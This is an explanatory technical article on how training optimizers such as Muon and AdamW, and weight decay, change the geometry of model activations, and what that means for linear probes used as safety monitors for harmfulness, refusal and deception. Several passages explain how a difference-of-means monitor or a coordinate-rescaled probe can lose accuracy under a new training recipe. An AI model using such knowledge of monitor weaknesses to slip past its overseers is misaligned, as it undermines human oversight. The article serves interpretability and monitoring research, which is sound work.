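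AdamW trained the embedding table in both versions of the Transformer, so Muon could affect the embeddings only through the gradients from the other layers. The result therefore does not show that Muon itself produces better embeddings. The models were also trained on the same amount of text but may not have reached the same loss. Probe accuracy rose steadily during training, so a model that learned faster would have scored higher for that reason alone.

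The gap may also close with more training. Fu and colleagues probed eight released models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and the probes for the last digit reached a kappa of at least 99.4 on all of them. All eight models predate the adoption of Muon by large developers, so a model evidently does not need Muon to make last digits almost perfectly readable.

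Probe scores also depend on how a label groups the examples. In the Muon-trained Transformer, kappa was 85.4 for the remainder mod 10 but only 63.5 (70.8% accuracy) for the remainder mod 5. The last digit determines the remainder mod 5, so converting the mod-10 probe's predictions would give the right remainder at least 86.9% of the time. The mod-5 probe does worse because it has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 in one class, and a single linear score may not be high for both groups and low for all the others. "Harmful" covers weapons, fraud and self-harm, so by analogy, separate probes for each might work better than one probe for all of them, and a new optimizer might affect each one differently.

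### Why separated averages are not enough

Researchers often look for number concepts with Fourier analysis, which measures how strongly the embeddings repeat as one counts upwards. A spike at period 10 means that something about the embeddings recurs every ten numbers. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every language model that Fu and colleagues examined, but not every model supported a working probe. They explain why by separating two kinds of variation:

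- The between-class scatter S_B measures how far the average embeddings for different remainders lie from the overall average.
- The within-class scatter S_W measures how far individual numbers lie from the average for their own remainder.

For N numbers, they prove that the total Fourier power at period T and its harmonics, Φ_T, equals N times the trace of S_B, the total variance of the class averages. They also prove in Theorem 1 that if Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide and no linear probe that relies on differences between them can beat chance. The second part of the theorem is that Φ_T can be arbitrarily large while the best linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance.

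The proof of the second part writes each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below it. It then gives each number a one-dimensional embedding:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

A sets the distance between the class averages and B sets the spread within each class. With T = 3, A = 1 and the numbers 0 to 8, the embeddings for two values of B are:

| Numbers | Remainder | Embeddings, B = 0.1 | Embeddings, B = 10 |
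|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 | 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 10, 20 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 1 | 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1, 11, 21 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 2, 2.1, 2.2 | 2, 12, 22 |

The class averages are 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1 when B is 0.1, and 10, 11 and 12 when B is 10. They are one unit apart in both cases, so S_B is 2/3 and Φ₃ is 6. When B is 0.1, cuts at 0.6 and 1.6 separate the classes perfectly. When B is 10, the remainders along the line run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. A three-class linear classifier can divide a line into at most three intervals, so it gets at most five of the nine numbers right. With more numbers, the advantage over guessing almost disappears. For the last digits of the numbers 0 to 999, the best possible accuracy in this construction is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

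What matters is the ratio of between-class to within-class variance along the best direction v:

λ = max over v of (vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v)

This ratio is 100 when B = 0.1 and 0.01 when B = 10. In more than one dimension, large scatter does less harm if a probe can subtract it. Suppose each embedding had a second coordinate equal to m. With B = 10, a probe with weights (1, −10) would compute (r + 10m) − 10m = r and classify every number correctly. Scatter prevents a probe from reading a concept only when it covers the directions in which the class averages differ and the probe cannot use other coordinates to remove it.

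An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had more Fourier power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its λ was about a hundred times smaller and probes on it did no better than chance. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections like a transformer's, the LSTM's kappa for the last digit rose to 39.

The theorem also helps to interpret the optimizer results. In each of the three architectures, Muon and AdamW produced nearly identical Fourier spectra but different probe scores. The spectra show power relative to the typical frequency, so the overall balance between the two kinds of scatter was probably similar for both optimizers. They probably differ in how the within-class scatter lines up with the class averages, although the team did not measure this separately for each optimizer.

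The same problem could affect a safety monitor that uses a difference-of-means vector. The vector's length measures only the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless requests. If a new training recipe leaves that length unchanged but spreads harmless requests further along the same direction, the monitor will make more mistakes even though the vector looks as strong as before.

### Addition problems with and without a need for remainders

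To test a task that requires remainders, Fu and colleagues trained new Transformers only on addition, with two random seeds for each optimizer. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three. In 617,945 + 512,388, for example, the last groups sum to 1,333, so the model has to output 333 and carry 1. Each output token is therefore a sum mod 1,000, which also determines the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, because all three divide 1,000. Models trained with Muon and AdamW developed the same Fourier peaks, and probes read all three remainders almost perfectly.

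The other version used sums of at most 999, so each number was a single token and no sum wrapped around. Nothing in this task favored grouping numbers by their last digit. Probes stayed near chance under both optimizers, and the Fourier spectra varied with the optimizer and the random seed. One AdamW run suddenly learned to solve new problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the other never did.

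The team confirmed the tokenizer's role with six-digit sums. The expected structure appeared when the tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most numbers a single token.

These results suggest that the choice of optimizer matters least for concepts that the training task requires. Harmfulness might be such a concept in a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests, since the model has to tell them apart from harmless ones. Whether a statement is a lie often makes little difference to the next token, so the optimizer and the seed could matter more for lying. Both predictions are extrapolated from experiments on arithmetic.

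### Margins at each layer

Ruan and colleagues compared optimizers by logit margin, the score (logit) of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. If an image classifier gives "beagle" a logit of 7, "basset" 4 and "tabby cat" 1, the margin for a picture of a beagle is 3. A negative margin means the classifier was wrong.

The vision experiments used ViT-S, a 22-million-parameter vision transformer trained on the ImageNet photo collection with Adam, SGD and Muon. The language experiments used GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters, trained on web text with Adam and Muon. SGD was left out of the language experiments because it does not train such models effectively. The learning rate was tuned separately for each optimizer, and every model except the larger GPT-2 was trained with three random seeds. In the vision experiments, "Adam" means AdamW. The language experiments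 used no weight decay, so Adam and AdamW are the same there.

At each layer before the last, the team fitted a linear map from the activations to the model's own final logits, whereas researchers train a safety probe on labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". The margin from each map measures how far the model's final answer has formed by that layer. At the last layer, the team computed the margins with the model's own prediction head instead of a separate probe.

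Muon had the largest margin at most layers of both ViT-S and the smaller GPT-2. At the last layer of ViT-S, Muon's average margin was 3.29, which was 5% higher than Adam's (3.13) and 20% higher than SGD's (2.74). It is unclear whether these figures measure robustness to noise, because the paper describes the images as corrupted in the main text but as clean in the appendix.

The difference was smaller in the larger GPT-2, whose margins averaged −3.04 across layers with Muon and −3.07 with Adam. Negative margins are normal for this model because its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and many continuations are plausible.

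### Linear probes for new image classes

Another experiment by Ruan and colleagues is closer to how people build safety probes. They froze each trained vision model and fitted a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to classify images from a new dataset. They did this with four datasets. EuroSAT contains satellite photos of different types of land, and the other three cover flowers, food and cars. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, an older design than the vision transformer. The table shows average test accuracy in percent.

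| Model and dataset | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, EuroSAT | 94.52 | 94.73 | 94.86 |
| ResNet-18, flowers | 82.80 | 84.76 | 85.84 |
| ResNet-18, food | 66.72 | 68.67 | 68.93 |
| ResNet-18, cars | 49.24 | 52.48 | 52.96 |
| ViT-S, EuroSAT | 95.58 | 95.46 | 95.80 |
| ViT-S, flowers | 84.57 | 84.69 | 85.99 |
| ViT-S, food | 71.58 | 69.22 | 71.86 |
| ViT-S, cars | 44.75 | 40.37 | 46.43 |

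Muon came first in all eight cases, but some of its leads are too small to mean much. On cars, for example, Muon beat Adam by 1.7 points with ViT-S, while Adam's standard deviation across seeds was 2.0. SGD beat Adam on all four datasets with ResNet-18 but trailed it on three of them with ViT-S. As with Mamba-2, the architecture affected which optimizer gave the better probe.

For both models, accuracy differs far more between datasets than between optimizers. A linear classifier identifies land types with about 95% accuracy and car models with about 50%, whichever optimizer trained the network. If safety concepts behave the same way, probe accuracy will depend more on how hard the concept is to read than on the optimizer. The comparison matched training budgets rather than loss, so some of Muon's lead may be due to its network having learned more.

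### A theorem about margins at equal loss

Ruan and colleagues address the question of equal loss with a theorem, in a much simpler setting. The classes form m groups of n classes each, such as breeds of dog, cat and bird. Each class has one input vector, with an entry of size a shared by its whole group and an entry of size b ≥ a unique to the class. A single linear layer, initialized at zero, learns to identify the class. All classes are equally common, and training takes infinitely small steps without momentum. Adam's update becomes the sign of the gradient, and Muon's orthogonalization is exact.

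Under these assumptions, each optimizer produces logits that two numbers describe. The number u is the gap between the correct class and the others in its group. The number v governs the separation between groups, and the gap between the correct class and any class in another group is

q = ((n − 1)u + v) / n

The ratio v/u stays fixed throughout training for two of the optimizers. It is √(1 + a²n/b²) for Muon and 1 + an/b for Adam, which is always larger. Since v exceeds u, q also exceeds u, so the nearest wrong answer belongs to the same group and the margin is u. The loss is

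L = ln(1 + (n − 1)e^(−u) + n(m − 1)e^(−q))

Take three groups of three classes, with a = b = 1. The ratio v/u is 2 for Muon and 4 for Adam. Solving for u at a loss of 0.1 gives these gaps:

| Optimizer | Gap within a group (the margin) | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 3.59 | 4.79 |
| Adam | 3.08 | 6.15 |

Adam reaches the same loss while separating the groups more clearly and the classes within each group less clearly. By the theorem, when there are many groups and many classes per group, Muon has a larger margin than Adam at every loss, and a larger margin than gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small. The proof covers the comparison with gradient descent only at losses above a threshold, which is 0.14 for three groups of three classes but about 8 × 10⁻¹² for thirty groups of thirty.

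In the same example, the result could reverse for a different concept. A probe for "dog" against "cat" depends on the gap between groups, which is larger under Adam. If harmfulness acts as a broad property shared by many words and requests, then under this theory it would be no easier to read in a model trained with Muon. Muon would help with finer distinctions, such as between a question about poisoning someone and a question about treating poisoning.

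The theorem also leaves out within-class scatter, because each class has only one input vector. In Fu and colleagues' analysis, scatter determines whether a probe succeeds. In the nine-class example, the logits of the classes are distinct enough under both Muon and Adam for a linear probe to recover any grouping of the classes perfectly, so the difference in margin there doesn't indicate whether a concept is readable.

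### What a larger margin means for another concept

With a margin of 3, the model's answer changes only if noise shifts the difference between the top two logits by more than 3. A model with larger margins is therefore more robust on the task it learned than one with smaller margins, as long as noise affects both models' logits by the same amount. Another of Ruan and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 is consistent with this. On text with artificial typing errors, the smaller model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 37.9 when trained with Muon and 39.7 with Adam.

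These margin results do not necessarily apply to a harmfulness probe, because the margin describes the directions that separate image classes or next tokens, and harmfulness may lie along other directions with different scatter. Margins also depend on scale. Doubling every logit doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so a larger margin can reflect longer vectors rather than better separation.

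In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) use a margin-to-spread ratio, which is the average gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones divided by the standard deviation of the wrong ones. For example, if the correct logit is 6 and the wrong logits are 1, 2 and 3, the average gap is 4, the standard deviation is 0.82 and the ratio is 4.9. Doubling all the logits doubles both the gap and the standard deviation, so the ratio avoids the problem of scale.

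The language models had 30 to 600 million parameters and were trained on between 150 million and 154 billion tokens. The ratio was higher for Muon with little training data but higher for AdamW with a lot, even though Muon consistently reached the lower pretraining loss. Their ranking on performance after fine-tuning reversed in the same way. With fine-tuning on a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 training tokens per parameter for the smallest models but at only 10 for the largest.

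Fu and colleagues trained their Transformers on about 30 tokens per parameter, so Muon's advantage in their probes might not last with longer training. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues measured next-token logits and fine-tuning rather than concept probes.

### Linear readability when the output fails

A model's answers can also be a poor guide to what a new probe could read. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers mod 113, using Muon for the hidden matrices and AdamW for the rest. After the models had learned the task, their accuracy sometimes collapsed within a single step. In one run it fell from 100% to 0.9%, which is about chance.

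The collapse in these runs came from an update to the prediction head. The activations still contained the answer, and new linear classifiers trained on them reached 98% to 100% accuracy on held-out problems. Someone who judged these models by their output margins would have wrongly concluded that they had lost the concept.

The result was less reassuring in four models that rescaled the activations to a standard size, as most large language models do. In these models, an update to the embeddings caused the failure. New linear classifiers reached at least 98% accuracy just before that update and between 3% and 94% just after it, so a single update could destroy much of the readability. The experiment shows why a probe test should fit new classifiers to the activations instead of relying on the model's own predictions. But the models were tiny and trained far beyond the point of solving their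 task, and some AdamW-only runs collapsed too, so the results do not show that Muon makes language models fragile.

### The missing test on safety concepts

A direct test would train two language models that differ only in their optimizer and then fit the same probe for deception, harmfulness, truth or refusal to each. Several recent studies come close without making that comparison:

- *Linear probes for harmful requests.* *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes from four base models on later versions of the same models. The probes ranked requests about as well as before, even though the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The later versions came from distillation and instruction tuning, not from a new pretraining optimizer.
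- *Harmfulness during training.* The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* followed several kinds of harm through the pretraining of one open model, OLMo. The directions grew in length early on, then shrank and settled, and the different kinds of harm never merged into a single direction.
- *Deception and sabotage.* *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon, but for training the probes rather than the language model. Muon gave a slightly lower validation loss for two probes that read many tokens at once (0.049 against 0.053 for one of them). AdamW did much better for an ensemble of small neural networks, at 0.24 against 0.40.

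The last of these results is a practical reason to train both models' probes in the same way when running the missing test.

Other work shows that optimizers change a model's activations but does not report the effect on any particular concept. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that activations were much sparser (more entries at or near zero) in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Muon. The position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Alistarh, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) argues that the optimizer affects what kind of solution a network learns as well as how fast it learns. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), it is an open problem in what sense differently trained large models learn similar representations, partly because researchers have no single way to measure similarity.

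The results on numbers and images suggest that a refitted probe for harmful topics would work on both models, perhaps with a difference of a few points in accuracy. They are weaker evidence about refusal, which chat models learn mainly after pretraining, and about deception, which depends on more than the topic of a text.

Fu and colleagues have released models from their study, so a first test for harmful topics could take little compute. A researcher could run the same paired questions through a Muon version and an AdamW version and compare the probes at every layer. These models have had no chat training, so testing refusal would first require giving both versions the same safety training.

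## How the optimizer spreads variance around a concept

Two models can make identical predictions and still need different probes, because the loss does not determine how much the activations vary in each direction. In Jiang and colleagues' model, stretching the context vectors leaves every prediction unchanged if the token vectors shrink to match. But such a stretch can make a difference-of-means direction less accurate.

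A useful measure here is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two classes' average probe scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. For a probe with weights w,

d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

where δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. If the scores are Gaussian and equally spread in both classes, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

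Suppose the within-class variance is 1 on each of two axes and δ is (0.71, 0.71). A probe along δ has a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. Tripling the second coordinate changes δ to (0.71, 2.12) and the variances to 1 and 9. A probe along the new δ has a d′ of 0.78 and an AUROC of 0.71. A refitted probe that corrects for the variances still has a d′ of 1, but its weights now point along (0.71, 0.24).

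Trained networks with equal loss also differ internally. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues trained language models with different optimizers to the same validation loss, then rounded the weights and the inputs of the linear layers to 4 bits. The models performed about equally well before rounding. Afterwards, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW averaged 62.5% on three benchmarks, while the one trained with Muon averaged 47.8%. They did not probe for any concept, but the same rounding is unlikely to have affected the models so differently if they had the same internal structure.

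### Soft and hard effective rank

Effective rank summarizes how evenly variance is spread. To compute it, researchers take the covariance matrix of the activations, find its eigenvalues (the variances along its perpendicular principal directions) and divide each by their sum. The resulting shares pᵢ add up to 1. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, use two versions:

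Soft rank: R₁ = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Hard rank: R₂ = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

If k directions share the variance equally, both ranks are k. They differ when a few directions dominate. For example, if one direction carries half the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally, the soft rank is 20 and the hard rank is about 4. The hard rank mainly reflects the strongest directions because squaring the shares makes the small ones count for little.

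The stretch in the earlier example, which gives variances of 1 and 9, lowers the within-class soft rank from 2 to 1.38 and the hard rank from 2 to 1.22, although the activations carry the same information. A lower effective rank alone is therefore not evidence that a model has lost a concept.

### Wider layers under AdamW and Muon

Jha and Reagen measured effective rank in the feed-forward network of each transformer layer, which expands the vector it reads from the residual stream into a wider hidden layer and then writes a result back. They trained GPT-style models on 3.15 billion tokens of educational web text, starting from a 160-million-parameter design and varying the hidden layer's width from one to eight times that of the residual stream. To the effective rank R at width D they fitted the power law

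R ∝ D^β

When the exponent β is 1, doubling a layer's width doubles its effective rank, and when β is 0, widening the layer does not raise its effective rank.

They fitted the law separately for common, mid-frequency and rare tokens, with each group covering about a third of all token occurrences. The table shows the exponents for hard rank. Dion, a relative of Muon, equalizes only some of the directions in each update, here a half or a sixteenth.

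| Optimizer | Common tokens | Mid-frequency tokens | Rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Muon | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Dion, 1/2 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Dion, 1/16 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

For rare tokens, doubling the width raised the hard rank by about 36% with AdamW and 103% with Muon. The exponents for soft rank's growth with width were closer together, at 0.62 for AdamW and 1.03 for Muon. When Dion equalized only a sixteenth of the directions in each update, the exponent was close to AdamW's, which suggests that the number of directions equalized matters. The gap between AdamW and Muon remained after the learning rate was retuned, and it also appeared in models based on a 350-million-parameter design, where the rare-token exponents were 0.39 for AdamW and 1.13 for Muon.

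The power law explains only 66% of the variation in AdamW's ranks for rare tokens and 36% for mid-frequency tokens. Jha and Reagen treat the weaker fits as showing a direction rather than a precise value.

To check whether AdamW was simply slower, the project page for *Optimizer-Induced Spectral Scaling Laws* (2026) compares 12,000 steps of AdamW with 6,000 steps of Dion at a rank fraction of 1/16. The two had similar perplexities at every width, such as 30.5 and 30.7 at four times the residual stream's width. Yet across all tokens, the hard-rank exponent was 0.03 for AdamW and 0.50 for Dion. AdamW's exponent had been 0.29 after 6,000 steps, so longer training moved it further from Dion's. The wider AdamW models lost hard rank faster than the narrower ones while their perplexity kept improving.

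This is good evidence that models with equal loss can have different geometry, but it compares AdamW with Dion, not Muon. Muon reached a perplexity of 27.9 at the same width, and AdamW did not match that even with twice the steps, so the contrast between AdamW and Muon holds at equal training length rather than equal loss. The measurements also come from inside the feed-forward networks, whereas most safety probes read the residual stream.

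### Effective rank in the residual stream

Ruan and colleagues measured soft rank on the output of each transformer block, where researchers usually place probes. The table shows averages over twelve layers and the share of the total captured by the ten strongest directions.

| Optimizer | GPT-2, effective rank | GPT-2, top ten | ViT-S, effective rank | ViT-S, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.1 | 86% | 1.9 | 96% |
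| SGD | – | – | 3.4 | 92% |
| Muon | 16.0 | 83% | 6.9 | 89% |

Muon had the highest average effective rank in both models, though SGD's was higher than Muon's in layers 7 to 10 of the vision transformer. The comparison gave each optimizer the same training budget but did not match their losses.

Ruan and colleagues' formula uses the raw activations, while Jha and Reagen first subtract the average activation. A large vector common to all inputs therefore counts as a dominant direction in the first method and disappears in the second. Such a vector doesn't hinder a probe, because the probe's offset b can cancel it. Part of the gap in the table could come from such common vectors rather than from differences between inputs.

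They also prove that Muon has a higher effective rank than Adam at equal loss in their simplified classification problem. In the earlier example with three groups of three classes, the logits vary along eight directions, of which six separate classes within a group and two separate the groups. The group directions are four times as strong as the within-group directions under Adam and twice as strong under Muon, so the effective rank is 3.7 for Adam and 6.3 for Muon. Adam's rank is lower only because it separates the groups more strongly, so the lower rank does not weaken broad distinctions.

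### When even variance helps a probe

Spreading variance more evenly can make a concept easier or harder to read linearly, depending on the direction that separates the class averages. Suppose the averages are one unit apart and the within-class variance is 9 on one axis and 1 on the other. A second model has the same total variance, but with 5 on each axis.

| Variances | Where the averages differ | d′ | AUROC |
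|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | Quiet axis | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 9 and 1 | Loud axis | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 5 and 5 | Either axis | 0.45 | 0.62 |

If the class averages stay equally far apart, evening out the variance makes a concept on the high-variance axis, the worst case, easier to read linearly. It makes a concept on the low-variance axis harder to read, and this loss is larger than the gain. For a concept in a random direction, the best linear probe's average d′² would therefore fall from 0.56 in the uneven model to 0.20 in the even one.

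An optimizer may move the class averages too. Two equally common classes whose averages are g apart add g²/4 to the total variance along the line between them. A rise in effective rank can therefore mean either that weak concepts have grown stronger, which helps probes, or that noise has spread into low-variance directions, which hurts them. This ambiguity is a reason to measure variance both between and within classes, and Fu and colleagues' theorem on within-class scatter gives the same reason.

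The variances also affect which kind of probe works best. A difference-of-means probe uses w = δ, while a covariance-aware probe uses w = Σ⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to noisy directions. If the class averages are still one unit apart but differ equally on both axes, the difference-of-means probe has a d′ of 0.45 in both models. The covariance-aware probe has a d′ of 0.75 in the uneven model and 0.45 in the even one. Whether the concept seems less readable in the even model therefore depends on which probe is used.

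Covariance-aware probes need more data. For Kimi K2, with 7,168 entries in the residual stream, Σ has about 25.7 million distinct entries, and a matrix estimated from a few hundred prompts has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal:

w = (Σ + cI)⁻¹δ

A large c brings the probe close to the difference of means, and a small c makes it correct more strongly for the estimated variances. The best value depends on how the variance is spread, so a value chosen for an AdamW model may be wrong for a Muon model.

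### Rare facts and rare safety concepts

Muon's equal treatment of directions should matter most for what is rare in a model's training data. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this using facts. It treats some of a transformer's weight matrices as memories that map a question's vector to an answer's vector. If s is the vector for "The United Nations headquarters is located in" and o is the vector for "New York City", the matrix stores the fact by including the product osᵀ. A matrix that stores many facts is the sum of such products.

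Researchers used Adam, Muon and SGD to train a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared often and most rarely. All three optimizers reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On the rare ones, Muon learned faster and more evenly than Adam, and SGD did worst.

Their theorem explains the difference in a one-layer model of facts after a single training step from zero. Suppose a fifth of the facts account for 80% of the training data. Each common fact then appears 16 times as often as each rare one, and gradient descent raises its score 16 times as much. With 1,000 facts, a step large enough to give the common facts a probability of 99% leaves the rare ones at about 0.2%. Muon brings both to nearly 99%. Adam also learns evenly if each fact's vector has its own coordinates, but if the vectors share coordinates,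 some facts may lag far behind. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) also finds that Muon makes more uniform progress on common and rare components, again in a linear model.

The benefit came mostly from applying Muon to the feed-forward matrices and the attention matrices that carry content between tokens (the value and output matrices). In a separate test on ordinary web text, applying Muon only to these matrices gave a validation loss of 3.59, compared with 3.57 for Muon on all attention and feed-forward matrices and 3.92 for Adam on everything. Applying Muon only to the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, gave 3.89. The matrices that benefit include those that write to the residual stream, so probes there could plausibly detect the effect.

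No one appears to have tested this on a rare safety concept. The closest match would be knowledge about a rarely mentioned poison or weapon, which resembles a fact about a rarely mentioned person. An AdamW model might catch up with more training, as the released models did with last digits. Deception is a worse match because people lie with common words. Jha and Reagen's rare-token results don't cover deception, because they grouped activations by token frequency and a lie such as "The door is locked" contains no rare tokens. Wang and colleagues measured whether the model answered correctly, but its activations can contain information that its answer doesn't reveal.

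Learning weak signals faster can also backfire. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment in which a network could classify images either by the digit shown or by a pixel cue. The pixel cue was more dominant than the digit in the final Muon model, but less dominant in the SGD model. This result could reverse on other data. By analogy, a Muon model might represent an incidental feature of harmful prompts more strongly, and a probe could learn that feature instead of harm.

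### Outlier activations and Adam's preferred coordinates

The argument so far depends only on how much variance each direction has, not on whether the high-variance directions line up with individual coordinates. In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning, because rotating them and adjusting the weights to match would change almost nothing. In practice, a few coordinates often have far larger activations than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attributed this to Adam, which scales the step for each coordinate separately.

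Caples and Neuhaus (2024) supported this with a small experiment in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD until both reached the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps. They measured outliers by excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the standardized activations, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and about 995 for a vector of 1,000 entries with only one nonzero entry. The Adam model's excess kurtosis ended above 100, while the SGD model's stayed near 0 throughout training.

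Other work links the outliers to the coordinates in which Adam does its scaling. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages, and found that this effectively eliminated the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that outliers depended on whether the optimizer scaled each coordinate separately, as AdamW does, or did its scaling in a rotated basis, but not on the batch size.

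Muon does not scale coordinates separately, so it might also remove outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training recipe | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon, including the embeddings | 361.35 |
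| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the architecture | 0.04 |

One change replaced the per-coordinate scaling factors in each normalization layer with a single factor. The other added a trainable matrix after the embeddings and another before the prediction head to spread outliers across coordinates. The second row is closest to how most developers use Muon, and in that row Muon alone removed little.

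Vlassis and colleagues compared six optimizers and found that Muon had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation and Shampoo had the highest, even though neither scales coordinates separately. Separate scaling therefore doesn't fully explain the differences between optimizers, at least on this measure.

A noisy outlier coordinate can ruin a difference-of-means probe. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 1 on average on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, while an unrelated outlier coordinate has a standard deviation of 50. With 100 prompts per class, the two averages on the outlier coordinate will differ by about 7 by chance. The estimated direction then points mostly along the outlier coordinate and has a d′ of about 0.003, compared with 1 for a probe on the useful coordinate.

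Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation largely corrects for a high-variance direction that lies along a single coordinate, but does much less when that direction is spread across many. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives both a variance of 5. Rescaling then shrinks both equally, so only a probe that uses the full covariance can correct for the noise. Per-coordinate rescaling that works on an AdamW model could therefore fail on a model whose activations are less aligned with the coordinates. This is an inference from the geometry, not a result from testing safety probes.

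The largest outliers, called massive activations, are usually less of a problem for probes that read the last token, because they sit mainly at one position, often the first token, and barely change between inputs. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that AdamW's scaling sustains them even where the raw gradients are too weak to do so. The coordinates that carry them vary with the random seed. Three versions of the 410-million-parameter model Pythia had no coordinate in common among their top three, so a list of coordinates to exclude from a probe would not work even for a model trained with the same recipe and a different seed.

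### Different solutions with shared concepts

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that we should expect such differences. A neural network's loss has many minima, and optimizers that take different paths can reach different ones. In their view, the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer helps determine which of those training can reach.

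Muon's tendency to raise effective rank may not generalize to other optimizers, even closely related ones. Park and colleagues trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits under three different shufflings of the pixels, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo had a lower effective rank than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and they forgot less of the earlier tasks. Yet Park and colleagues note that Shampoo's update rule is the same as Muon's if Shampoo keeps no running statistics. The networks and tasks were very different from language-model training, so the direction of the effect may depend on the setting as well as the optimizer.

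Other evidence suggests that differently trained models converge on similar representations. Fu and colleagues found nearly identical Fourier spectra with Muon and AdamW. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which varied the task rather than the optimizer, almost all models trained on different geometric tasks about cities came to represent the cities' coordinates.

These findings are compatible with the position of Pascanu and colleagues. Models trained with different optimizers can learn the same concepts but represent them with different strengths and different amounts of surrounding noise. This is a reason to refit probes on the new model rather than assume that the concept has vanished or that the old probe still fits.

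A common measure of similarity can hide such differences. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, takes two models' centered activations X and Y on the same inputs, with one row per input, and computes

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖), where K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The result is 1 if the activations differ only by rotation and overall scale. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which proposed the measure, found that image networks trained from different starting points were similar mainly in their highest-variance directions.

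Suppose two models share one pattern of variation with variance 9, and each has another pattern with variance 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other model. Their CKA similarity score is 81/82, or about 0.99. If the first model's weaker pattern tracked deception, deception would be linearly readable in that model but absent from the other, despite the high score.

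## Changing the weight decay

Stronger weight decay during pretraining seems to make common concepts easier to read linearly, though it may erase rare ones. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models at several decay values and found that linear probes for sentiment and news topic were usually more accurate when decay was stronger. In a toy model from another study, strong decay removes rare features. Neither study probed for deception, refusal or harmfulness.

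### Linear probes at each decay value

Han and colleagues trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with AdamW. Within each row of the table, they varied only the decay coefficient λ, which is usually 0.1.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Decay values | Value with the lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | Ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | Ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 |
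| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 0, 0.1 and 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | Eleven, from 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.1 |

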